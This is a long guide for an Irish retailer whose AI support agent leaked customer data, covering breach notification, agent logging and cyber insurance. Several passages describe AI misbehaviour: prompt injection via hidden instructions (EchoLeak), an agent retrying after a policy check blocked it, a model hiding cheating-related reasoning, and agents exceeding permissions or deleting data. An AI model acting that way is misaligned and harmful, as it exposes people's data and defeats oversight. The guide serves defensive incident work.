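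Regulators can fine a company for leaving known facts out of a breach notification. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach in which attackers obtained access tokens for Facebook accounts. Most of the fine was for the design of Meta's systems, but €8 million was for a notification that lacked information Meta could and should have included.

### Filing in phases

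If the controller does not have all the information at first, Article 33(4) lets it provide the rest in phases, without undue further delay. The EDPB recommends saying in the first notice that more will follow and agreeing with the authority when to send it. The retailer might promise an update by Thursday on the database's access records and another once it knows why the agent chose that ticket.

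A company can also use an update to withdraw its report. In the EDPB's example, a company reports losing a USB stick with customer data, finds it misfiled in its own offices and asks the authority to amend the notification. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

Agents can repeat the same error many times before anyone notices. If the retailer found on Tuesday that its agent had posted similar exports in 14 other tickets, each would strictly be a separate breach. The EDPB allows one bundled notification when several breaches involve the same type of data and happen in the same way within a relatively short period. If the agent had also overwritten delivery addresses, that breach would need its own notification.

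A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must still notify and give reasons for the delay. An ongoing investigation is a weak reason, because the controller can file in phases while it investigates.

### Telling the people affected

The GDPR requires the controller to tell individuals about a high-risk breach without undue delay, which the EDPB takes to mean as soon as possible. The regulation sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If there is an immediate threat of identity theft, the notice to individuals may come before the notice to the authority.

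The message must explain in clear and plain language what happened, what the likely consequences are, what the controller has done and whom to contact. Its main purpose is to help people protect themselves. For the retailer's customers, the most useful sentence would be a warning to change their password anywhere else they have used it. "Our automated support system posted your details where a contractor's staff could read them" is clearer than "a technical issue occurred", but customers do not need to know how the agent selects tickets.

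California prescribes the notice's format in more detail. The notice must be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and use set headings for what happened, what information was involved, what the business is doing, what the recipient can do and where to find more information. The retailer could use the same headings for its European customers, but it would have to add the likely consequences of the breach to meet the GDPR's requirements.

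A genuine warning can look much like a scam, since both tell people to act quickly and change a password. Business Quarter reports that 46% of 1,000 UK adults surveyed for Exclaimer, which sells email products, had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer has an interest in the result, but its advice to give recipients an independent way to check a warning is sound. The retailer could put the same notice on its website and tell customers to type in its web address themselves.

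### Early filing and over-reporting

Judging by Spanish figures, notifying an authority rarely leads to an investigation. The AEPD received 2,765 breach notifications in 2025 and referred only 11 for further investigation, or about one in 250 (apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025* (2026)). The AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026) tells controllers that a notification does not necessarily open a formal procedure.

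These figures do not show that notifying protects a company, because they don't cover companies that stayed silent. The 11 may also include most of the serious cases. A retailer that stored passwords in readable form has more reason to worry than the average suggests. But staying silent would be a second offence. In the Facebook password case, the Irish regulator also fined Meta for not notifying in time.

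Over-reporting also does harm. Unnecessary notices take up the authority's time, and unnecessary messages to individuals are worse. Organisations in Spain sent more than 200 million messages about high-risk breaches in 2025, roughly four for every resident. People who receive that many warnings may stop reading them, including any that tell them to change a password.

Premature reports can also mislead investors. After some American companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material, a senior SEC official asked companies in May 2024 to disclose such incidents under a different item.

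A controller in doubt should therefore notify the data protection authority early and be more selective about contacting individuals. Suppose the retailer notifies the Commission on Monday and learns from the contractor's records on Wednesday that no person or program ever opened the file. The retailer can then send the Commission an update and skip the formal breach notice to customers, though it will still need to explain briefly why their passwords no longer work.

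## Reconstructing the leak from the agent's logs

By Monday evening the Irish retailer has told the Data Protection Commission that its agent posted a customer file where outsiders could read it. In later updates, the retailer has to establish whose data the file contained, how many people it covered, who received it and whether anyone can still access it. The answers depend on what the retailer's systems recorded on Friday evening.

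The retailer needs different records for each question. The database query and the rows it returned show whose data leaked. The tool call that posted the file shows where it went, and the ticket system's own records show which accounts could open it and which did. To find out whether the exposure continues, the retailer has to trace every copy the agent made, including any in its memory, and check that the key no longer works. To explain the leak, the retailer also needs the agent's instructions, the material it read, any approvals, and the versions of the model and configuration.

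The records also have to distinguish the agent from its users. If an agent logs in with a support manager's account, the database will record the agent's exports as the manager's. The AEPD treats digital identities for users, agents and the agents' components as a tool for tracing and auditing, and suggests verifying an agent's identity cryptographically. When an agent works for a particular employee, the log should name both.

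### A sample log

A good log of the retailer's leak might contain these entries from Friday evening:

| Time | What the log recorded | What the retailer could not tell without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:02:10 | Agent "support-7" starts a scheduled run, with no employee involved; model and configuration versions | Whether a person or the agent made the export, and whether a recent update played a part |
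| 18:02:12 | Instructions: answer open tickets and attach supporting records where useful | Whether the retailer had itself told the agent to attach files |
| 18:02:31 | Agent reads ticket 5512; full text of a message from the contractor asking which deliveries arrived late | Whether hidden instructions prompted the export |
| 18:03:02 | Query for names, email addresses and order histories, with no filter; 3,000 customer numbers in the result | Whose data leaked, and how many people to count |
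| 18:03:40 | New export file and its digital fingerprint; the file includes the export tool's settings, with database key 12 | Whether the file in the ticket is the one the agent made, and which key to disable |
| 18:04:29 | Permission check: allowed. Human approval: not required | Whether someone approved the disclosure or the agent got round a check |
| 18:04:33 | File posted in ticket 5512; 14 contractor accounts have access | Who could read the file, and from when |
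| 18:04:40 | Summary of the ticket saved to memory, with no customer data | Whether another copy survives that a later task could expose |

The contractor had asked about late deliveries, but the agent's query had no filter, so the file covered everyone. This suggests a mistake rather than an attack. The retailer should still read the raw text of the message, including any text not visible on screen.

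The retailer has to combine the agent log with the access records of the ticket system and the database, so the clocks of all three have to agree. In summer, Irish time is an hour ahead of UTC, which many systems use, so comparing timestamps without converting them could make a lookup from before the leak appear to come after it.

Navaie would also record the purpose and legal basis of each step, the recipient's region, and any mechanism for transferring data abroad. With those fields, the retailer could also tell the regulator whether the data left the EU.

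### Entries that do not answer the question

A log can have an entry for every step and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the result. With such a log, the retailer would know that its agent had used the customer database on Friday, but not which customers were affected. It might have to assume that all of them were.

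Investigators also need a record of failed attempts. In another example from the same paper, an agent sends an email after reading customer records. The log contains both steps, but it omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An investigator who sees only the successful email cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the check. Similarly, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats the sequence of actions, rather than a single action, as the unit of harm.

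Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires a fact that no relevant log entry has a field for, nobody can determine from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events it contains. Suppose the retailer requires human approval before a customer file goes to an outsider. If its log has no approval field, the retailer can't tell from the log whether the agent complied.

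An empty field is also ambiguous, because the approval may never have happened or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. The sample log similarly uses "not required" instead of a blank.

Passing work between agents creates another gap in the logs. If the retailer's support agent had asked a second agent to prepare the export, investigators with a log that named only the second agent would look in the wrong place. They need a record of the whole chain, from the person or schedule that started the task to the service that returned the data.

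Keeping better records doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis was weaker on delegation, because its records identified whatever made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

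### From what happened to why

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. It covers three kinds of cause: system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the agent's task, tools and information at the time) and cognitive errors (visible flaws in how the agent handled that context). The term "cognitive errors" does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

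The retailer's leak has a cause of each kind. The export tool wrote its own settings, including the database key, into the file. The agent could export the whole customer table when it needed only a few orders. The agent also answered a narrow question with a full list. If the retailer corrected only the agent's answer, for instance with a stricter instruction, the next legitimate export would still contain a database key.

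Public accounts of incidents rarely contain enough detail for this kind of analysis. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but it is unclear from the public advisories whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning traces and records of how Microsoft had changed its defences.

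Activity logs may not be enough to reconstruct a leak. For example, screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that someone accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues recommend also keeping details of each tool, such as its version, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before and after use.

### The agent's own explanation

When asked on Monday why it attached the file, the agent generates a new answer from whatever information it has then. If that information no longer includes Friday's run, the agent may still give a plausible reason. A leading question such as "Did the message trick you?" makes the answer even less reliable.

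A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a task, is better evidence than an account the model gives during the investigation, because it was written earlier. But it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research that found such mismatches, and a 2025 study in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

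The retailer should therefore use the trace to find things to check. Suppose it contains the sentence "The contractor is authorised to see customer records." The retailer then has a reason to search the agent's instructions and memory for an outdated document containing that claim. The sentence alone does not prove that the contractor had permission, or that this belief led the agent to post the file. If the search finds such a document, the retailer can cite it in its update to the Commission without relying on the agent's account.

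Running the task again can also help. The AEPD recommends keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness, so that an organisation can repeat a decision. The retailer would rerun the task with invented customers and no connection to live tools, since repeating the fault could otherwise leak real data again. If the agent attached the full list in 30 of 100 test runs, the fault would still be there. The test would not prove what caused Friday's leak, and it may be impossible if the model provider has withdrawn the version used that day.

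### What the GDPR and HIPAA require

Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires a controller to document every breach so that the supervisory authority can verify compliance. A short breach file can be enough, but the controller needs underlying records to fill it in. The GDPR does not expressly require those records to include an agent log. Ireland's regulator has enforced the documentation duty, and poor documentation contributed to its fines against Twitter and Meta.

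Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and does not mention logs either. An agent that only looks up train times may need very few logs. One that could export every customer's data without leaving a usable record would be much harder to defend.

HIPAA's security rule is more explicit. At 45 CFR 164.312, it requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information. A hospital must also regularly review records such as audit logs and give each user a unique name or number. The rule defines a user as a person or entity, so it may not require a separate login for an AI agent. But if an agent shares a nurse's login, the hospital can't tell the nurse's actions from the agent's, which defeats the purpose of the requirement.

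Missing logs are a particular problem for a hospital because HIPAA (45 CFR 164.414) gives it the burden of proving either that it sent all the required notices or that the incident was not a breach. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but it is unclear whether this covers every raw audit log.

### The AI Act's logging rules and the agents they leave out

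The EU AI Act has more detailed logging rules, but they do not apply yet and will cover only high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specifically require logs to record tool calls, approvals or recipients. A company could therefore have a log that seems to meet Article 12 and still struggle to reconstruct a leak.

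An AI system's provider and its operator must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can provide otherwise. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's. An operator that rents an agent may control few of the logs, so its access to the rest depends largely on the contract.

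Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The dates now in force, from the text on EUR-Lex, are:

| System | When the logging and retention duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products and safety components under Annex I, except in sectors with separate arrangements, such as machinery | From 2 August 2028 |
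| High-risk systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The retailer's support agent falls outside these rules because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, and access to a large database does not make an agent high-risk. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that answers shoppers, writes software or books business trips normally would not. Some systems within the listed areas are also exempt, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

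For products, the amendments exclude AI used only for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules could cover an agent that controls a lift's doors, but probably not one that books the lift's maintenance visits. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, which may help in less clear cases.

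The amendments mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the kinds of technology an assessment body is qualified to examine, but the code does not make every agent high-risk. These articles will therefore not require logging for most office agents, and after a leak their operators will have whatever records they chose to keep.

Operators that do fall under the Act may not be ready. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the dates moved, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system. They may also have no one who knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can easily check by asking someone to produce the record of one ordinary agent task from last month.

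### Keeping logs from becoming a second leak

A log that stored every row the agent retrieved would be another copy of the customer list. If it also stored the key, everyone with access to the log could open the password table. In a summary of the Spanish guidance, Alston & Bird warns that intruders who reach an agent's activity logs and connected systems may extract entire chains of personal data.

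According to the AEPD, logs let an organisation trace actions and deter abuse, but they can also subject the employees who use an agent to excessive surveillance. They might also later be reused for another purpose, such as adjusting a language model.

The GDPR's minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose. This leaves room for detailed logging, because investigators usually need to know whose data leaked but don't need to read the data again. The sample log has customer numbers, field names and a fingerprint of the file, but not the customers' names or orders. It also records the key's number instead of the key itself.

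Identifiers are not always enough to reconstruct a leak. If an agent describes a customer's illness in its own words, only the text of the message shows what the agent disclosed, so the operator has to keep the message, preferably encrypted and accessible to very few people. Customer numbers are still personal data, and they become useless to an investigator once the operator deletes the table that links them to names.

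The AEPD's main recommendations for logs are:

- Record only what adequate traceability and security require.
- Pseudonymise the log, so that it does not directly identify users.
- Set strict deletion periods that suit each category of data and each component.
- Keep content out of the logs of shared components, such as a language model that serves several departments.

The last recommendation is what the AEPD calls a selective "no log" policy. Suppose the retailer uses the same model for customer support and personnel matters. A single log of the model's prompts would combine customers' complaints with employees' sickness records. Under the AEPD's approach, the model's own log would record only the origin and type of each request, while separate support and personnel logs would hold the content. The disadvantage is that there is no backup if one of those logs fails.

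Under the same guidance, operators should also record the information that each of an agent's reasoning processes handles, the sources the agent consults and the services it uses. Operators can follow both recommendations if each log has a clear purpose and limited access, but not if they put everything in one searchable archive just in case.

Navaie suggests keeping traces compact and recording only a sample of low-risk events, which saves money. But the retailer would probably have classed a reply to an ordinary ticket as low-risk. A safer rule is to sample only internal steps and record every call that sends out or changes data.

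### How long to keep the records

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for agent logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can buy things through a user's accounts. In 2025 they reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

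Keeping logs for thirty days would have been enough for the retailer, which found its leak within three days, but not in the Salesloft case, where months passed between the first intrusion and the thefts from customers. An operator could keep full messages for a month or two, and a smaller record of times, tools, customer numbers and recipients for a year. That would preserve the basic facts of an old leak without keeping every conversation for that long.

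Some model providers offer approved customers agreements under which they store no inputs or outputs by default. Data can then leak from fewer places, but the operator has to keep its own copies of prompts and responses because the provider will have none to hand over.

### Work on shared standards

Records are hardest to combine when agents from several organisations work on one task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility for these records. Developers would build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. Operators would protect the logs and set up alerts. Whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents would keep the records consistent across organisations. Buyers can use this proposal as a specification, but it is not binding.

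Standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST sought comments on a project about identifying and authorising AI agents, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have a project, numbered 24970, on logging by AI systems. Researchers have also proposed signed tokens that specify what an agent may do and for whom. Nian and colleagues point out that such a token covers the moment of authorisation, not everything the agent does afterwards.

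Common formats would also let investigators compare incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis in AI safety is at an early stage, and finding patterns across cases requires a shared taxonomy and reporting system. If every operator describes a misdirected file differently, a fault in a widely used export tool could look like dozens of unrelated mistakes.

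### Preserving and analysing the evidence

The retailer should copy the agent's records before anyone repairs or restarts it, provided this does not delay disabling the key. Shutting down an agent can erase its working memory, and an update can overwrite the configuration that was running on Friday. The copy should include the agent's log, instructions, memory, tool list and permissions. The retailer should also suspend automatic deletion and ask its suppliers to do the same. An insurer may want the same records.

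If a customer asks the retailer to erase their data during the investigation, the retailer does not necessarily have to delete the evidence. Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for data that a controller needs in order to comply with a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. These exceptions would not justify keeping the whole log indefinitely.

Other people may later question whether someone altered the records. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this in four levels:

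| Level | How it works | What it would mean for the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | Anyone with access can edit entries without trace | An administrator could remove the approval check unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | The sequence survives, but no cryptographic check protects each entry |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a digital fingerprint | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
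| 3: signed | A digital signature covers entries or batches | The Commission could verify the log without relying on the retailer's system |

*Agent Flight Recorder* surveyed existing approaches and found only two that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. It proposes anchoring such records on a blockchain, so that there is an outside copy to compare against. A company worried about one small leak may get enough protection by sending fingerprints of its records to a separate system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

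A signature on a log proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed. The log can still omit a step or contain a false statement that the agent wrote. The software that runs the agent should therefore record tool calls itself, and the agent should not have permission to edit those entries.

When logs are missing, researchers can sometimes recover some information from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 21% and 25%. An operator has to install the method before the leak, and it cannot show who received a file or whether anyone approved it.

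Agent logs can run to thousands of entries, so investigators will often want an AI model to help read them. Sending the logs to an outside model carries the same disclosure risk as sending it the customer list. The retailer's contract with its model provider might permit this, but it was probably written for support tickets rather than passwords and security records.

According to HSF Kramer, when Hugging Face analysed the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, commercial AI services refused to process the attack commands. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a downloadable model on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in-house. It advises having a capable, vetted model ready before an incident.

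If the leak began with prompt injection, the log contains the attacker's instructions, and the model that reads the log might follow them too, even if it runs in-house. The retailer should mask the keys in that model's copy of the evidence and give the model no tools that could send anything out.

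## Notifying the insurer and establishing cover

The Irish retailer needs lawyers and investigators, and perhaps a call centre. A cyber insurer may pay for all of them, but often only if it approves them first. The retailer should therefore call its insurer on Monday morning, before hiring anyone, even though it does not yet know whether its policy covers a mistake by an AI agent.

### Which policies may pay

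In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, one of them a data breach, and said that each engages different policies. They did not say which policy pays for which loss, as Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, points out. The usual division is roughly this:

| Policy | What it normally pays for | When it might matter after an agent leak |
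| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Legal advice, investigation, notices, customers' claims, regulatory defence, some fines and lost income | The operator's agent exposes customer data |
| Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) | Claims by customers who lose money because a technology product or service failed | A shop sues the supplier of its rented agent |
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include publishing private material | A customer sues because an agent published private details |
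| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against senior managers over how they ran the company | Investors say that directors misled them about the agent's safeguards |

The law firm Fenwick likewise associates data breaches involving AI with cyber policies, and software errors with tech E&O. General liability is less likely to cover the leak than the table suggests, because American insurers have had a standard exclusion for disclosures of personal data since 2014. The retailer doesn't sell technology and no one has sued its directors, so its cyber policy matters most.

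Fines are the least certain item of cover. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a British cyber policy, covers regulatory penalties by applying the law of whichever relevant place "most favors coverage". This helps only if one of those places allows the fine to be insured, and courts in many European countries may not allow it. The retailer should budget to pay any GDPR fine itself.

### Testing a real policy on an agent's leak

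Beazley issued that policy to the British Kendo Association for the year from March 2026, at a premium of £124 before tax. Its definitions and main exclusions do not mention AI. Insurers call such a policy "silent". Whether it covers an agent's mistake depends on wording written without agents in mind.

The policy defines a data breach fairly broadly, as the theft, loss or "Unauthorised Disclosure" of personal or third-party information, and doesn't require a hacker or a careless employee. Personal information includes anything that counts as personal information under a breach notification law, so the retailer's email addresses and order histories should qualify.

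The policy covers only disclosure in a manner the organisation has not authorised, and without the "knowledge of, consent or acquiescence" of its senior people. The insurer's best argument would be that the retailer authorised the disclosure, because it had told its agent to attach supporting records where useful and the permission check allowed the post. But that instruction hardly authorised the agent to give a contractor 3,000 customers' details and a database key. The insurer's argument would be much stronger if a director had seen similar exports in other tickets and let them continue.

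#### Is it unauthorised access if the agent had permission?

Some parts of the policy require a "Security Breach", which includes a failure of computer security to prevent unauthorised access or use. It is unclear whether an agent with a valid login counts as an unauthorised person, or as a person. However, Beazley's definition also includes "the use of Computer Systems in an unauthorised manner", which could cover an agent that uses its own permissions to do something nobody wanted. A policy without those words would be harder to apply to such an incident.

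The distinction affects deletion more than disclosure. Suppose an agent with permission to tidy up old records deletes the whole customer table. Beazley's policy pays to restore data only if the cost results directly from a security breach, so the company would have to show that the agent used the system in an unauthorised manner and that computer security failed to prevent it. If the agent also leaked data through a similar mistake, the policy might clearly cover only the leak.

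Prompt injection raises the same problem, because the attacker may never log in. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites whether it counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" as an example of a contested question under silent policies. Beazley's wording may cover a leak even if it doesn't count, because unauthorised disclosure includes "disclosure resulting from phishing", and hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending out a file are much like a phishing email that tricks an employee.

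The trigger can also be narrower at the start of an incident. In a sample form from Chubb, one trigger for response costs is an actual or reasonably suspected "Network Security Failure". A company whose agent has posted a file in the wrong place should check whether the form has another trigger for privacy incidents before relying on the network security one.

#### Does cover for employee error reach software?

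Beazley's definition of "Insured" includes employees and individual contractors, and it defines an individual contractor as a natural person. An AI agent is neither, but it doesn't need insurance because nobody can sue it. The organisation pays for notices and faces claims, and the policy insures the organisation too.

The definition can even help the operator. Beazley excludes criminal and malicious acts by an insured, and an agent that breaks into a restricted folder is not an insured, so its conduct could not trigger that exclusion. But if a policy covers only a "negligent act by an employee", the operator would have to trace the leak to a person, such as the engineer who gave the agent too much access. That will often be possible, but it would be harder if the engineer had set reasonable permissions and the agent had bypassed them.

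### Faults the company already knew about

If an engineer had warned in an internal message that the support agent could export every customer's record, and nobody fixed it, the warning would not by itself defeat a claim under Beazley's form, because its main exclusions include no general one for poor security. Endorsements and other insurers' forms can be stricter. In 2015 the American insurer Columbia Casualty tried to recover a $4.1 million settlement from Cottage Health, a hospital group, under an exclusion for failing to follow minimum security practices. The court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the exclusion applied.

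Beazley excludes acts or events that happened before the policy began if a member of the "Control Group" of senior people knew by a specified date, or could reasonably have foreseen, that they might lead to a claim or loss. For the kendo association, that date is 1 March 2024, so the exclusion would not apply to a permission fault that managers first discovered in June 2026.

Policies also differ on whose knowledge counts. Beazley's control group includes directors, officers, the most senior lawyer, the risk manager and people in similar positions. Chubb's sample form also lists the chief information security officer and the chief privacy officer, who are more likely to have read a report about an agent's permissions, but neither group includes ordinary engineers.

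### Exclusions for AI

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Another, CG 40 48, reproduced in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only personal and advertising injury.

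The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent that runs on a language model would fit this definition. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so an exclusion may apply even if AI is not the main cause of the loss. But these forms change little for a company whose general liability policy already excludes data disclosures, and they do not alter its cyber policy.

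Some individual insurers have gone further. Berkley filed an exclusion for specialty policies that applies to the use, development and deployment of AI, as well as vendor relationships, employee training and public statements about AI. Hinton (2026) explains in *RAND Read The Filings*, a summary of a report by the research organisation RAND, that the exclusion would apply to securities litigation over a company's exaggerated AI claims. If investors sued the retailer's directors for overstating its control of the agent, a D&O policy with this exclusion probably would not pay.

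A broad AI exclusion can also apply to losses with ordinary causes. The retailer's export tool, which is conventional software, wrote the database key into the file. The retailer could therefore argue that the exposed key was not an AI loss, but its insurer would answer that an AI agent made the export and posted it. Nick Studer, head of the risk business at the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of many losses (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

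Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all of them use the exclusions yet. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms. The filings therefore show that insurers want the option, but not how many companies have lost cover.

### Policies that name AI

Coalition, a cyber insurer, has taken the opposite approach. It added an endorsement for an "AI security event", in which AI causes a failure of computer systems' security (Coalition, 2024). In *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026), Coalition promises broader cover. It treats an agent's accidental deletion of a database as a cause of loss in itself, and lists wrongful data sharing by an AI chatbot as covered.

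The retailer would want the contract itself to contain that promise. Under the 2024 wording, an insurer could argue that an agent using valid permissions caused no failure of security. Coalition later stated that its policy now defines a security failure to include AI-specific events, but the statement is marketing and carries a disclaimer. Phillips's article criticises both broad exclusions and silence, but it adds little independent support because it repeats parts of Coalition's argument almost word for word.

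Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public material named it, and they treat the result as an upper limit on cover because the contract may cover less. A buyer can ask the insurer to confirm in writing that "unauthorised disclosure" includes disclosure by the company's own AI agent using permissions the company gave it.

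Other AI insurance covers different losses. Munich Re insures developers and operators against problems such as underperforming models, false outputs and privacy violations. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers poisoned training data and violations of the EU AI Act, among other things, but it is for companies that build their own AI applications, so a shop that only rents an agent would have little use for it.

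Armilla and AIUC sell standalone AI policies, and testing is part of what they sell because they need to know how a particular system behaves. Armilla assesses a model before insuring its performance, and AIUC links its insurance to a certification standard for agents that requires regular outside testing. Useful tests for data leaks would include hiding instructions in customer messages and requesting records that the agent should not disclose. A certificate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves if the agent has received a new model or an export tool since it was tested.

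Some designs may be too risky to insure without changes. Leung and colleagues recommend adding controls before insuring agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which is much the same combination that the AEPD's "Rule of 2" forbids. An insurer could reasonably require the retailer to have a person approve the support agent's large exports, or to remove the agent's ability to make them.

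### Insurers' position after the 2026 intrusions

The intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's agents prompted cyber insurers to review their policy wording. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), MSIG, QBE and Beazley were doing so in August. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

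However, an agent may leak data without a conventional incident. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix vulnerabilities. The agent exploits one, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no hacker, and there may be no unauthorised access at the start. Some insurers might treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event, and targeted exclusions for such cases are under discussion. Insurers are also considering exclusions for a single model failure that affects many companies at once.

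By November, public warnings sounded more pessimistic. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells risk evidence to insurers, said that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). This does not necessarily contradict the August reports, because many of the known exclusions are for general liability and management policies, while the August interviews concerned cyber insurance. Kenneally and the specialist insurers also have a commercial interest in the problem.

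Most policies probably remain silent. RAND put the largest group of insurers in that category, although it inferred this partly from the absence of other filings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, similarly places much of the risk in existing policies whose prices do not reflect it. Insurers that have not charged for a risk have a reason to reconsider it at renewal, so a company should compare the wording of each renewal, including the endorsements, with the previous year's.

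No public court ruling appears to have decided whether a cyber policy covers a data leak caused by an AI agent, and no insurer appears to have published the outcome of such a claim. In October, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date." Predictions about policies that don't mention AI are therefore based on the policies' wording rather than on how insurers have paid.

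### What to do before hiring anyone

The retailer should disable the key first, since its own engineer can do that without spending money, and then call the insurer's incident line. Beazley's is open 24 hours a day, and the policy requires notice of an "actual or reasonably suspected" breach as soon as practicable after discovery. The retailer does not have to establish that the policy covers the leak before calling.

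The final deadline in Beazley's policy is 60 days after the policy period ends. For the kendo association that is 29 April 2027, but waiting until then could breach the duty to notify as soon as practicable. Prompt notice also helps protect cover for later claims. If a customer sues a year after the leak, Beazley treats the original breach notice as notice of the circumstances behind the claim. A company with several policies should notify each insurer that might have to pay, because notice under a cyber policy may not count under a directors and officers (D&O) policy.

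The call should also settle who will handle the response. Beazley's policy forbids the insured to "incur any expense" or admit liability without written consent, apart from small settlements within its retention (the part of a loss the policyholder pays itself). Under PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, an American form for lawyers, the insurer chooses response firms from its panel in consultation with the policyholder. A company with a preferred investigator should get that firm approved when it buys the policy.

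Using the insurer's firm can also be cheaper. In a British policy from Coalition (2026), no retention applies to covered forensic costs if the policyholder uses Coalition's own response team. The retailer should still ask whether the team knows how to investigate AI agents, because a firm that only looks for intruders might miss the instructions and permissions that led to the export.

None of this should delay the notice to the Data Protection Commission. Under Beazley's policy, complying with a breach notification law is not an admission of liability. However, the policy forbids payments and promises without the insurer's consent, so the retailer would need consent before offering customers compensation. The policy also excludes discounts and coupons from the damages it covers, so the retailer would probably have to pay for a €10 voucher for every affected customer itself.

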